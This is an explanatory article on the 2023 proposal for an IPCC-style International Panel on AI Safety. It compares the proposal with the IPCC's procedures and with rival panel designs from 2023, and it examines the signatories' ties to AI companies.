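# The 2023 Proposal for an International Panel on AI Safety and Similar Think-Tank Designs

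## What does an expert panel like the IPCC do, and why was one wanted for AI in 2023?

In October 2023 a small group of AI executives, an investor and several heads of policy institutes proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS), a standing body of experts that would report regularly to governments on what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what dangers they pose. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses published climate science for governments. People still argue about the idea because companies hold much of the evidence such a panel would need, two of the signatories ran AI companies, and the panels governments later set up follow the proposal only in part.

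The IPCC's members are 195 governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, according to the fact sheet *What is the IPCC?* (IPCC, 2024), and a UN General Assembly resolution that December defined its task. The core of that task was to provide "internationally coordinated scientific assessments" of climate change and its impacts, along with "realistic response strategies" (quoted in Keating, 2026, *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief). Government representatives make the major decisions in plenary sessions and elect a Bureau of climate experts to guide the scientific work. The Bureau serves for a whole assessment cycle, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024). Hundreds of scientists volunteer their time to write the reports.

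An expert panel like the IPCC writes scientific assessments, which are structured expert reviews of existing evidence meant to inform decisions. The IPCC conducts no original research. Its authors read what other scientists have published, work out where the findings agree and conflict, and use a defined vocabulary to state how certain each conclusion is. A report may project the warming that would follow from different levels of emissions, or discuss what a given response would involve, but governments decide what to do. The IPCC describes this approach as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive".

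An assessment differs from an ordinary literature review mainly in the procedure behind it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes synthesizing evidence from forming scientific consensus, meaning general agreement among experts based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. Any competent researcher can publish a synthesis, but consensus needs a process that other experts and policymakers regard as fair. Bommasani looks to the IPCC for such a process, because IPCC authors settle disagreements by argument in repeated meetings, without votes, and describe in the text any they cannot settle. When he wrote, before the UN created its own AI panel, he could find no established process of this kind for AI policy, and he wanted NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, to start one.

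Governments use the results of the IPCC's laborious procedure, which is part of the case for copying it. Keating notes that experts credit the 2013–14 reports with informing the Paris Agreement's goal of holding warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

### How the IPCC makes a report

In each cycle, three working groups each write a main report. One covers the physical science of climate change, another covers its impacts and how people can adapt, and the third covers mitigation, or ways to limit warming. A synthesis report then combines the three.

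Work on a report begins with a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau nominate experts, and the Bureau selects those who will draft an outline. Governments then use the outline to decide whether the report should go ahead and to set its scope, schedule and budget, as the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains. They therefore settle the report's questions before its authors start work, and they sometimes clash over those questions. According to the book chapter *Governmental Approval*, some objections to terms such as "fossil fuel" came from oil-producing countries that wanted to divert attention from the main drivers of climate change.

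Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, submitting detailed CVs. The working group's Bureau selects them by expertise, while also seeking a mix of regions, a balance of men and women, and both experienced and new authors. *How does the IPCC select its authors?* (IPCC, 2024) reports that 743 experts were chosen from about 2,827 nominations, roughly one in four, for the Sixth Assessment Report, the most recent complete one. The teams may include people from industry, so the IPCC model does not in itself exclude company researchers. A policy on conflicts of interest, meaning financial or professional ties that could bias an expert's judgement, applies to everyone.

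The authors write a first draft from the literature. They give priority to peer-reviewed work but may also use reports from governments and industry, which they have extra responsibility for checking. Papers must also meet a cut-off date. For the Sixth Assessment Report, journals had to accept them by roughly one to three months before the authors finished the final draft.

IPCC reports go through three rounds of review. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and anyone with relevant expertise can volunteer. The authors then revise the draft and add a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, a short account of the findings that matter most for policy. Experts and governments review this second draft at the same time. In the last round, only governments send written comments, on the final version of the summary. The Sixth Assessment Report received 206,478 comments, including 13,889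 from governments in the last round (IPCC, 2024, *How does the IPCC review process work?*). Authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers with the finished report.

The procedure ends in a plenary session, where government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, consulting the scientists who drafted it, until the participating countries agree on the wording. The scientists are there to keep every change consistent with the underlying report. Governments "accept" the full report as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating it line by line. After that, apart from minor editing, the authors may change it only to match the approved summary. The IPCC says in *How does the IPCC approve reports?* (2024) that government endorsement underpins a report's authority, though whether it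 helps or harms a panel is debatable.

### How long a cycle takes

An IPCC assessment report typically takes five to seven years, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023, three months before the IPAIS proposal, and should end with a synthesis report by late 2029, according to the IPCC's *Seventh Assessment Report*.

Governments set the schedule for the IPCC's reports, and sometimes they cannot agree on one. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes how, at the IPCC's October 2026 session in Addis Ababa, they failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when the three working-group reports should appear. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the talks with the budget also unresolved. One camp wants all three reports out in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", the formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. The other, in which India,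 Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal, wants one or more to come later.

Their stated reason is that scientists from poorer countries need the time to contribute properly. Some on the other side call it stalling. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a Reuters report, includes both claims and quotes Robert Vautard, a French scientist who co-chairs one of the working groups, as saying that governments normally approve such timetables in "a matter of minutes". It also notes that the United States, the IPCC's biggest funder, left in January 2026. The secretariat has told delegates to keep 1–3 December free for an online session, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026).

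Those who proposed an AI panel in 2023 could not have known about this deadlock. The IPCC they knew had completed six assessments.

### Why the model appealed in 2023

The worry in 2023 centred on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Governments adopted the term that November in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which applied it to "highly capable general-purpose AI models". The forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* reproduces the rest of the definition, which covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A system at the frontier in 2023 may no longer be there two years later, so any body that monitors the frontier has to keep changing which systems it examines.

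The companies that built these systems knew the most about them. Ian Bremmer, who heads the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, wrote in the IMF's *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023) that the private sector controlled "every aspect of AI". Some executives concluded that nobody could work out how to regulate the technology without hands-on experience of building it, according to Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence. In an interview for Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023), she rejected this view and compared it to asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change. She objected because of the companies' incentives and did not dispute that they had the data.

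The oversight that existed at this point was voluntary. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made commitments to the White House that included security testing before release and sharing information about managing risks, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Days later several of the same companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the responsible development of powerful AI, with an advisory board and a public library of best practices. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), the summary published by the Carnegie Endowment on 27 October, presents the panel as a complement to the commitments and the Forum.

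In their 2023 Financial Times op-ed, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, wrote of "lawmakers' basic lack of understanding" of what AI is, how fast it is developing and where the main risks lie. They gave this as a reason to inform politicians before they "charge head first into over-regulating". This description of lawmakers comes from two technology executives and should be weighed accordingly.

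Two weeks later, governments made their own, broader admission in the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI poses risks partly because the capabilities of these models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", and the wording does not exempt developers from that lack of understanding. This limits what a panel could achieve, because summarizing existing findings can help a great deal when legislators haven't read them, but much less when nobody has run the experiments. The Carnegie summary allows for this by leaving direct research to a network of safety institutes, while IPAIS shares the validated results and identifies questions that need more work.

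Timing also explains some of the appeal. The op-ed came out on 19 October 2023, before the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the summit was meant to consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development", and how internationally coordinated action could reduce them. Suleyman and Schmidt offered IPAIS as a practical outcome for the summit to work towards. Companies also took part. A UK government policy paper of 2 November (2023) lists Anthropic, Inflection, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others as meeting that day with leaders of ten countries and the European Union to discuss joint testing of new models.

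The comparison with the climate panel also came from outside the industry. At the G20 summit in New Delhi that September, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, had called for an AI risk body modeled on the IPCC.

Suleyman and Schmidt were drawn to the IPCC's restraint. They argued that a panel that does no primary research and makes no policy proposals avoids the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role, and is cheap to run. They also wanted the panel to give early warning, but the IPCC's assessment cycle is poorly suited to that. According to Suleyman's article with Bremmer, the computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for the previous ten years. If that rate held through a six-year assessment cycle, training computation would grow a millionfold between reports. An AI panel that started work at the end of 2023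 and kept to the IPCC's usual pace would deliver its first full assessment between 2028 and 2030. Both founding texts call for evaluations at regular intervals but don't specify how long the intervals should be.

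## What did the October 2023 proposal say, and who signed it?

Two months before the op-ed, *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023), an essay in Foreign Affairs, argued that governments needed at least three new international arrangements for AI, which it called "governance regimes". Only one of the three became the proposal for IPAIS.

### The larger plan of August 2023

Bremmer and Suleyman took their general approach from finance. The Financial Stability Board, whose members include central bankers, finance ministries and supervisors, looks for weaknesses that could destabilize the world's financial system and coordinates action against them. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted similar institutions for AI that would catch threats to global stability without stifling innovation, and they called this approach "technoprudentialism".

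The first regime would be a global scientific body to establish basic facts. Policymakers who can't agree on what AI is, or on what harm it could do, will struggle to regulate it. The body would regularly evaluate the state of AI, assess its risks, forecast scenarios and consider "technical policy solutions". Its reports would inform AI negotiations as the IPCC's reports inform UN climate talks.

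The second regime concerned the United States and China, which, according to the essay, both treat AI as a race that only one side can win. Bremmer and Suleyman hoped the two governments would still cooperate to slow the spread of systems powerful enough to threaten states. They suggested guardrails that a third party would police by applying arms control's monitoring and verification methods to advanced chips and data centres.

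For the third regime, Bremmer and Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, to prevent or respond to AI crises and deal directly with the largest technology companies. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board would need "the clear authority—and ability—to take it down", or to direct national authorities to do so. They considered the three regimes a minimum and also called for licensing, safety testing and product approval. Companies would help make the rules, but states would keep a final veto.

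The October proposal dropped the second and third regimes and renamed the first. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), a fact sheet from Bremmer's firm that accompanied the essay, called the scientific body an "Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence". In the op-ed it became the International Panel on AI Safety. An intergovernmental panel has governments as its members, as the IPCC does, whereas an international one needs only members from several countries. "AI Safety" is also a narrower subject than "Artificial Intelligence". Neither October text explains the new name, which may have been a matter of taste, but both changes fit the body that Suleyman and his co-signatories described.

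Suleyman and Schmidt called the panel a "necessary, measured and above all achievable next step". A sympathetic reader can take it as the first instalment of the August plan, but neither October text mentions that plan's other two regimes, or China. In August Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that voluntary pledges, including Inflection's own, were "no substitute for legally binding national and international regulation". In October Suleyman and Schmidt warned against over-regulation and put understanding first. The two views are compatible, since good rules depend on good information. But the August plan paired the scientific body with others that could act on danger, while the October panel would have reported to governments with no such partner.

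### What Suleyman and Schmidt wanted the panel to find out

In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman and Schmidt described the panel largely through the questions it would answer. These covered which models exist, what they can do, their technical specifications and risks, and where they might be in three years. They also covered who is deploying what and where, and what the latest research suggests about the future.

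A panel like the IPCC could answer only some of these questions. Researchers publish a great deal on what models can do and how fast they are improving, and experts could assess those papers much as IPCC authors assess climate papers. Far less has been published on the specifications of commercial models or on who is using them for what. Somebody would have to collect that information, mostly from the companies.

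Suleyman and Schmidt wrote that much of the most advanced work happens inside businesses, so the panel would need enough transparency from leading companies. It would have depended on those companies' goodwill, at least at first. They hoped it would become "a trusted body to report into" before any law required reporting, and that its existence would create expectations about what companies ought to share. Where it could not get full access, it would gather everything already public. Bremmer and Suleyman had gone further in August, wanting regulators to have an audit system that could "directly access core technologies".

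Receiving reports from companies is also different from reviewing literature. It is closer to the work of a statistical office, which the op-ed's phrase "a science-led collection of data" would describe quite well. A body can gather figures without running experiments, so this does not strictly contradict the promise to stay out of primary research, but it does weaken the claim that IPAIS would "work in the same way" as the IPCC.

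The comparison is weaker still when it comes to governments. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted a panel "staffed and led by computer scientists and researchers rather than political appointees or diplomats". That description fits the scientists who write the IPCC's reports but leaves out the governments that commission and approve them. Suleyman and Schmidt promised "a broad international membership" without saying whether the members would be states or individual experts. A panel that copied only the IPCC's scientific side would probably work faster, and no single government could hold up its reports. But it would lose the government endorsement that, in the IPCC's view, gives IPCC reports their authority, and Suleyman and Schmidt did not explain what would replace it.

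### The seven principles

Eight days after the op-ed, the Carnegie Endowment published the summary, in which Suleyman and colleagues listed seven principles that a new AI safety organisation should satisfy at a minimum.

The principle of "global engagement" calls for experts from around the world, so that "responsible governments and the private sector globally" will trust the research. The signatories did not define "responsible." The word could be a courtesy or a way to exclude some countries, and the difference matters for a panel meant to speak for scientists worldwide.

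The panel would be "science-led and expert-driven" and produce analyses "independent of opinion and commercial bias", while recruiting from the private sector as well as from universities, government and civil society. These aims can coexist, as they do at the IPCC, but the IPCC has a conflict-of-interest policy and the proposal's summary does not include one.

"Focused" means that the panel would deal with safety and security, which the signatories called "the most urgent AI governance challenge", and leave other matters to other bodies. They offered no argument for that ranking. Their mission statement is also broader than this principle. It has the panel giving "comprehensive clarity" on AI's "trajectory, uses, and so on", and an assessment of all uses of AI would go well beyond safety.

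Two principles are meant to protect the panel from outside pressure. To minimize "entanglement with politics", it would avoid acquiring regulatory or policymaking authority but still earn enough respect to inform national decisions. To be "independent", it would have "a stable funding base that allows for complete analytic independence". The signatories did not say where the money would come from. Governments, companies and philanthropists could each fund a panel, but each would bring a different kind of pressure, so stable funding alone would not make it independent.

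The principle headed "impartial" is the strangest of the seven because it concerns confidentiality rather than even-handedness towards countries and companies. The signatories explained it as a duty to "respect and protect corporate intellectual property", so that all major actors would feel comfortable sharing information "at a high level of detail". That is a reasonable concern, since a company will not show its methods to a panel that might leak them to a rival, and a panel that protected some companies' secrets better than others' would be partial. But a panel could keep every secret and still go easy on the companies that supplied them, especially if it relied on those companies to supply more. The promise to avoid commercial bias, which addresses that danger, appears under another heading and has no means of enforcement.

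The remaining principle concerns "internationally recognized benchmarks", which are standard tests for comparing AI systems and tracking their progress. The panel could refine how people gather information about AI and advance new benchmarks where existing ones fall short.

### How much the panel would do

The benchmarks principle fits poorly with the op-ed's promise that the panel would stay out of primary research. Suleyman and colleagues left direct research to the safety institutes, yet they also wanted the panel to rely on agreed metrics and indicators, and wrote that "where they are absent, it would help produce them".

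Producing a metric involves research. To measure how well a model can carry out a cyberattack, for example, somebody would have to choose the tasks, decide what counts as success, run the models, and check that a high score reflects real ability and not just familiarity with the test. Each choice could make one company's product look safer than another's, which would bring back some of the conflict of interest that the op-ed's restraint was meant to prevent.

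The IPCC's work is a partial defence, although the signatories did not use it. One of its task forces writes the methods that countries use to count their greenhouse gas emissions, so an assessment body can set measurement standards without doing much original science. "Help" might also mean only convening the people who build the tests. But greenhouse gas accounting rests on well-understood chemistry, while methods for testing AI systems for dangerous abilities were still new and unsettled in 2023, so a panel that had to create its own would have done far more than summarize research.

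Both texts contain a tension over the panel's role in policy. The op-ed says the panel should not make policy proposals, but a few lines earlier it says the panel should "keep tabs on both technical and policy solutions", a phrase that also appears in the summary. The two ideas are compatible if keeping tabs means describing what governments have tried and what happened, much as IPCC authors discuss ways to cut emissions without telling anyone to adopt them. The distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because reporting that one safety rule works and another does not strongly suggests which to choose.

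The signatories wrote in the mission statement that IPAIS would "initially" be "a purely fact-finding exercise", but they did not describe what it might become later or who would decide. Their principle rules out regulatory power, but it would still allow a panel to run its own evaluations or monitor whether companies keep their commitments. They also hoped that a successful panel "could pave the way for further cooperation", and "initially" may refer only to that. The ambiguity still matters to a company deciding how much to disclose, since it might tell a fact-finder things that it would keep from a future inspector.

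### What the proposal leaves out

The signatories acknowledged that the design was unfinished. Under "Key Issues for Further Discussion," they listed long-term funding, broad international buy-in, a governance structure suited to the panel's purposes, and measures to protect its credibility from politicization and controversy.

Anyone can look up who belongs to the IPCC, who nominates and selects its authors, and how its members settle disputes over wording. The IPAIS texts, by contrast, do not specify how many seats the panel would have, who would fill them or whether its members would vote. They name no host organisation or legal form and give no budget, although the op-ed said the panel would be "cheap to run". A UN body, a treaty organisation and a private non-profit could all satisfy the seven principles as written. A non-profit could start work within months, but governments would have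 no particular duty to listen to it. A UN body would have more standing but would take much longer to negotiate.

The title of the Carnegie text ends in "Summary", which suggests that a fuller proposal existed, but none appears to be public. Bremmer and Suleyman's December 2023 article for the IMF did not mention IPAIS. It returned to the five principles of their August essay, that AI governance should be precautionary, agile, inclusive, impermeable and targeted.

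Timing is probably part of the explanation. The summary came out five days before the Bletchley summit opened, and a short list of principles is easier for seven people to sign, and for governments to adopt, than a draft constitution. The drawback is that nobody can judge from the texts whether the panel would have been independent or well informed. Its independence would have depended on appointments and funding, and its information on terms of access that the signatories had not written.

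### The seven signatories

The Carnegie page lists seven authors. Two ran companies the panel would have had to assess, and two others had ties to such companies.

| Signatory | Post in October 2023 | Ties to AI companies at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder and chief executive, Inflection | Ran Inflection; had co-founded DeepMind and worked at Google |
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive, Anthropic | Ran Anthropic |
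| Eric Schmidt | Investor; chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 | Had invested in Inflection and Anthropic |
| Jason Matheny | President and chief executive, RAND Corporation | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment | None apparent |
| Ian Bremmer | President and founder, Eurasia Group and GZERO Media | None apparent, though his firm worked on the politics of AI |
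| Philip Zelikow | Historian and former US diplomat | None apparent |

Suleyman had the most connections. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and became a Google vice president for AI products and policy after Google bought it, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). He then started Inflection, maker of the chatbot Pi, with Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan. Inflection and Amodei's Anthropic had both made the White House commitments that summer. Both would have been obvious companies for the panel to ask for information, and like every other developer, they would have benefited from the principle that protects corporate intellectual property.

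Schmidt's financial interest is less obvious. He invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and in Inflection's June 2023 round, so the op-ed came from the head of an AI company and one of its investors. Carnegie's biographical note omits these investments and describes him as a former chief executive of Google and as chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government commission that had finished its work in 2021.

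Matheny had a formal role in Anthropic's governance but no financial stake in the company. In September 2023, Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to choose some of the company's directors, with Matheny as one of the first five trustees. About a month later, he signed the proposal for a panel that would examine the company. Counting Schmidt, three of the seven signatories had a link to Anthropic.

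The group also had personal links. PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Wants World to Treat AI Like Climate Change* notes that Schmidt was Google's executive chairman when it bought DeepMind in 2014, and in September 2023 he launched Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* in New York. In *The AI power paradox*, a video about the August essay, Bremmer (2023) called Suleyman "my good friend". These links do not count against the group's argument, but they make the seven signatures weaker evidence of wide agreement than those of seven strangers would be.

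Bremmer's firm had a more indirect interest. Eurasia Group's *The Geopolitics of AI* (2023) described the firm as "leading the charge on exploring AI from a geopolitical lens", and a political-risk consultancy can expect more business when heads of state take up AI governance. Many academics and think tanks have a similar interest in their own subjects. This kind of interest is much weaker than a stake in an AI developer.

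The proposal may have had other contributors. PYMNTS names Cuéllar, Amodei and Matheny as contributors, along with unnamed "other diplomats and business leaders". Hoffman, who co-founded Inflection with Suleyman, would be a natural candidate, but Carnegie does not list him, and any involvement is unconfirmed.

None of the seven signed on behalf of a government or led an organisation based outside the United States, although their first principle called for experts from around the world. This is a modest objection to a first draft, since others could have joined later, but it may have mattered more to the governments whose support the panel needed.

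The summary carried no institution's endorsement either. Cuéllar signed it as an author while he was Carnegie's president, but a note on the page says that "Carnegie does not take institutional positions on public policy issues" and that the views are the authors' own. Suleyman and Amodei backed a panel that would rely on companies like theirs to share detailed information, but neither October text contains a promise that Inflection or Anthropic would do so.

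## What other designs for a panel appeared in 2023?

The idea of an IPCC for AI was about five years old when Suleyman and Schmidt wrote their op-ed. In 2018 France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, which became the Global Partnership on AI, a looser forum for governments and experts. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023), covers this history and the researchers who supported the original plan. Kemp and others, for example, wanted a panel that would publish a full assessment every three years, roughly half the IPCC's interval, and take up urgent topics in between.

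Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven kinds. Panels belong to the kind that builds scientific consensus, and they have no power over anyone. By contrast, an "IAEA for AI" would have inspectors like those of the UN's nuclear agency. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries' AI oversight, and other countries would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified ones.

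Three designs for panels came out between May and July 2023. All three started from the IPCC but kept different parts of it.

### A panel for all digital technology

In May 2023 Joseph Bak-Coleman, James Mickens, Zeynep Tufekci and others published a comment in the journal Nature calling for an Intergovernmental Panel on Information Technology. Its subject would have been much wider than AI. According to Maas and Villalobos, it would study how new information technologies affect the world's "social, economic, political and natural systems". These technologies included search engines, online banking and social media, as well as large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

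*Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms* (2023) is a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, with which the three named authors are affiliated. It quotes a passage saying that the panel would represent "the interests of UN member states" and identify where "current levels of transparency are not generating sufficient insight". The panel could also stimulate research and encourage regulators to require more transparency and auditing.

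This would give the panel something useful to publish even when companies refused to cooperate. It could report that outsiders could not measure the effects of a company's products, and legislators could cite that finding when they demanded data. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors also thought the panel would have the leverage to persuade companies to share key data, presumably because governments would support it. But they expected it to have a harder job than the IPCC. Climate scientists have plentiful data and understand the main mechanisms well, while researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need.

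Neither the Berkman Klein Center's notice nor Maas and Villalobos's review covers how the panel would choose its experts or whether company researchers could serve on it.

Also in May, a group of researchers launched a panel on part of the same subject without waiting for governments. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), based in Switzerland, studies threats such as misinformation and manipulation by algorithms. IPIE (2023) announced its launch at that year's Nobel Prize Summit in Washington, with more than 200 affiliates, and promised neutral assessments for policymakers, industry and civil society. At least one member, a Stellenbosch University professor, joined by invitation (*SU's Herman Wasserman joins authoritative new global information environment expert panel*, 2023). The panel may also have had a place for companies, since a statement in The Guardian Nigeria's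 *Global disinformation experts launch Int'l Panel on Information Environment* lists "tech leaders" among the people an IPIE would convene, alongside data scientists, psychologists and journalists.

IPIE launched on 24 May and began publishing its first reports on 19 July, starting with a systematic review of ways to counter misinformation. This is some evidence that a panel of scientists can start work much faster than a UN body. But IPIE's founders had been organizing it since 2021, and its subject already had a large literature. One of the reports it promised at the launch drew on more than 4,500 research papers. A panel on the dangers of frontier AI would have had far fewer papers to review.

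The International Science Council, whose members come from the natural and social sciences, planned a more modest project, a checklist of the risks and benefits of AI and related technologies that it would keep up to date for governments, trade negotiators, companies and others. *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies* (2023), which describes the checklist, came out in the same month as the IPAIS proposal. The Council stated explicitly that the project would not be an assessment body, although such a body could use the checklist to organize its work.

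### The Global AI Observatory

*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) set out a much more detailed plan. Geoff Mulgan is a professor at University College London and Thomas Malone is a professor at MIT. Their four co-authors came from small organisations that work on cooperation, collective decision-making and AI. The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs published the proposal on 6 July. The Council is separate from the Carnegie Endowment, which published the IPAIS summary.

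GAIO would have had six activities. It would keep a worldwide database of AI incidents, with standard entries on what a system was for, how people were using it, and how its developer had trained and evaluated it. It would keep a registry of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, judged by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them and how much is at stake. It would also pool basic facts about AI, such as who is spending money on it and where. Working groups would study AI's effects on jobs, education, media and health care, including the benefits. GAIO would give governments options for regulation and perhaps model laws to adapt. It would also publish an annual report on the state of AI, with predictions mainly about technologies likely to come into use within two or three years.

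The database and registry would take GAIO well beyond the IPCC's reviews of published research. Both depend on somebody reporting each system or failure, but Mulgan and colleagues did not specify who would report or whether reporting would be mandatory. They did suggest incentives for whistleblowers like those the US government offers, which might bring out information that employers would rather keep private. GAIO would "ideally" also set rules for giving outsiders access to models so that they could examine them. These rules are the closest the plan comes to giving GAIO power over companies, and it includes no means of enforcing them.

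*FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (Brakel, 2023) also proposed a global incident database. Brakel's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had called in March 2023 for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments, and it wanted a new global agency to help enforce safety standards. A shared record of failures is useful both to people who want strict rules and to people who only want better information.

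GAIO's members would include governments, scientific bodies and universities, "among others". That phrase could include companies, but Mulgan and colleagues did not propose them as members. As at the IPCC, members would nominate the people who do the work, aiming to cover many disciplines and regions. The process would be as transparent as possible, to limit real and perceived conflicts of interest. The proposal has no equivalent of the IPCC's Bureau to choose among the nominees, and whoever made that choice would have a lot of influence over GAIO's findings.

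Mulgan and colleagues expected GAIO to assess new developments much faster than the IPCC does. They wanted it to gather contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens, which they thought essential for noticing new abilities in AI systems early. These contributors could report odd behaviour in a chatbot within days, but they would be less help with a system that a company was still testing privately, or with judging how serious a rare danger was.

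Like the IPCC, GAIO would concentrate on facts and leave governments to decide what to do. The model laws fit awkwardly with this. A country with few AI specialists would benefit from a draft it could adapt, but somebody has to decide how strict the draft should be, and a company or government that disliked the result could then question the panel's neutrality on everything else. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version of the proposal by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, lists only four activities and omits the model laws. It also omits the pooled facts about spending and uses, so the model laws may have been cut only to save space.

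The group was openly wary of industry. "The age of self-governance is now over," they wrote, and they expected to have to persuade large companies that attempts to control the agenda would not last. Mulgan and Siddarth made similar points in an essay for the magazine Noema, where they wrote that GAIO would earn much of its legitimacy through the quality of its work. The group did have a small link to industry. The essay's author note lists Divya Siddarth, one of the six, as working in Microsoft's Office of the CTO and holding several research posts.

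The Carnegie Council had its own plan for GAIO, in which the observatory would be one of five parts of a larger system. The Council wrote *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) with the engineering association IEEE and released it a day before Mulgan and colleagues' proposal. The other parts were a neutral organisation to identify the most widely accepted laws and standards, a body with limited enforcement powers, a set of certification methods, and free technical tools for auditing AI systems. The Council's GAIO would keep four registries, covering harmful incidents, new applications, the testing and update history of AI systems, and the origins of data, code and models.

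In this version, GAIO's reports would help others judge whether AI systems comply with agreed standards, and would be updated as close to real time as possible. GAIO would therefore supply evidence to an enforcer, which Mulgan and colleagues' GAIO would not do directly. That might make its findings matter more, but it would also give companies a reason to be careful about what they told it.

The Council was also firmer about the role of companies. It considered their technical help essential and welcomed their suggestions on norms, but said that "Corporations should play no final role in setting the norms" or in enforcing them. Because international negotiations are slow, it proposed starting GAIO inside an existing neutral organisation.

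### The Commission on Frontier AI

Also in July, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four kinds of institution that governments might need:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor whether they comply.
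- A Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies to spread access to leading AI systems, especially in societies that the market serves badly.
- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together and give them the computing power and models they need to work on safety.

Only the Commission is a panel like the IPCC. Ho and colleagues treated all four as idealized models and left open whether new or existing organisations should take on the work.

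People from AI companies also helped to design this panel. Of the eleven authors, Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe were at Google DeepMind, Miles Brundage was at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto was also a contractor for OpenAI. They were researchers and policy specialists rather than chief executives. The others had no obvious reason to favour the industry. Most were academics, including Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the International AI Safety Report, and one, Rumman Chowdhury, had criticised the industry's view of regulation.

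Ho and colleagues gave the Commission a wider subject than its name suggests. It would assess how AI could help poorer countries develop, how regulation affects innovation, who gets the benefits, and which abilities of advanced systems could be used for harm. The IPAIS signatories would have limited their panel to safety and security. There is a diplomatic case for including benefits, because countries that build no frontier AI have more reason to join a panel that also studies what they could gain from it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that researchers made this argument in 2024 about a UN panel.

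Ho and colleagues wanted the Commission because experts disagreed about basic questions, such as whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. They thought the disagreement might get worse as AI spread and had more effects. They also thought some dangers might require international action before any harm occurred, which is difficult to organize without a widely accepted account of where the technology is heading. The Commission would bring together an internationally representative group of experts to produce that account.

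The first obstacle Ho and colleagues discussed was the shortage of research. They noted that 234 scientists from 66 countries had written a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 scientific papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was much thinner, and the systems were changing quickly. Ho and colleagues suggested that the Commission could organize conferences, publish research agendas and write a "Conceptual Framework" to give researchers a common language. They took the last idea from IPBES, an intergovernmental panel that assesses research on biodiversity. The Commission would then help to create the literature it was supposed to assess. That seems sensible for a young field, although the people who write a research agenda have some influence over what the field later finds.

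Other critics thought the shortage was more serious. Maas and Villalobos cite Roberts's argument that nearly two decades of international scientific assessments came before the IPCC, and that AI governance had nothing comparable. They add that, without decisive evidence, a panel might increase disagreement among AI researchers instead of settling it.

This objection is strong against a panel that promises consensus, but weaker against one that only promises to explain where experts disagree. IPCC authors already describe the disputes they cannot settle, and a government that knows why experts disagree about a danger is better informed than one that has heard only one side. But Ho and colleagues wanted consensus so that governments would act together, and a report full of disagreements would give governments little reason to do so.

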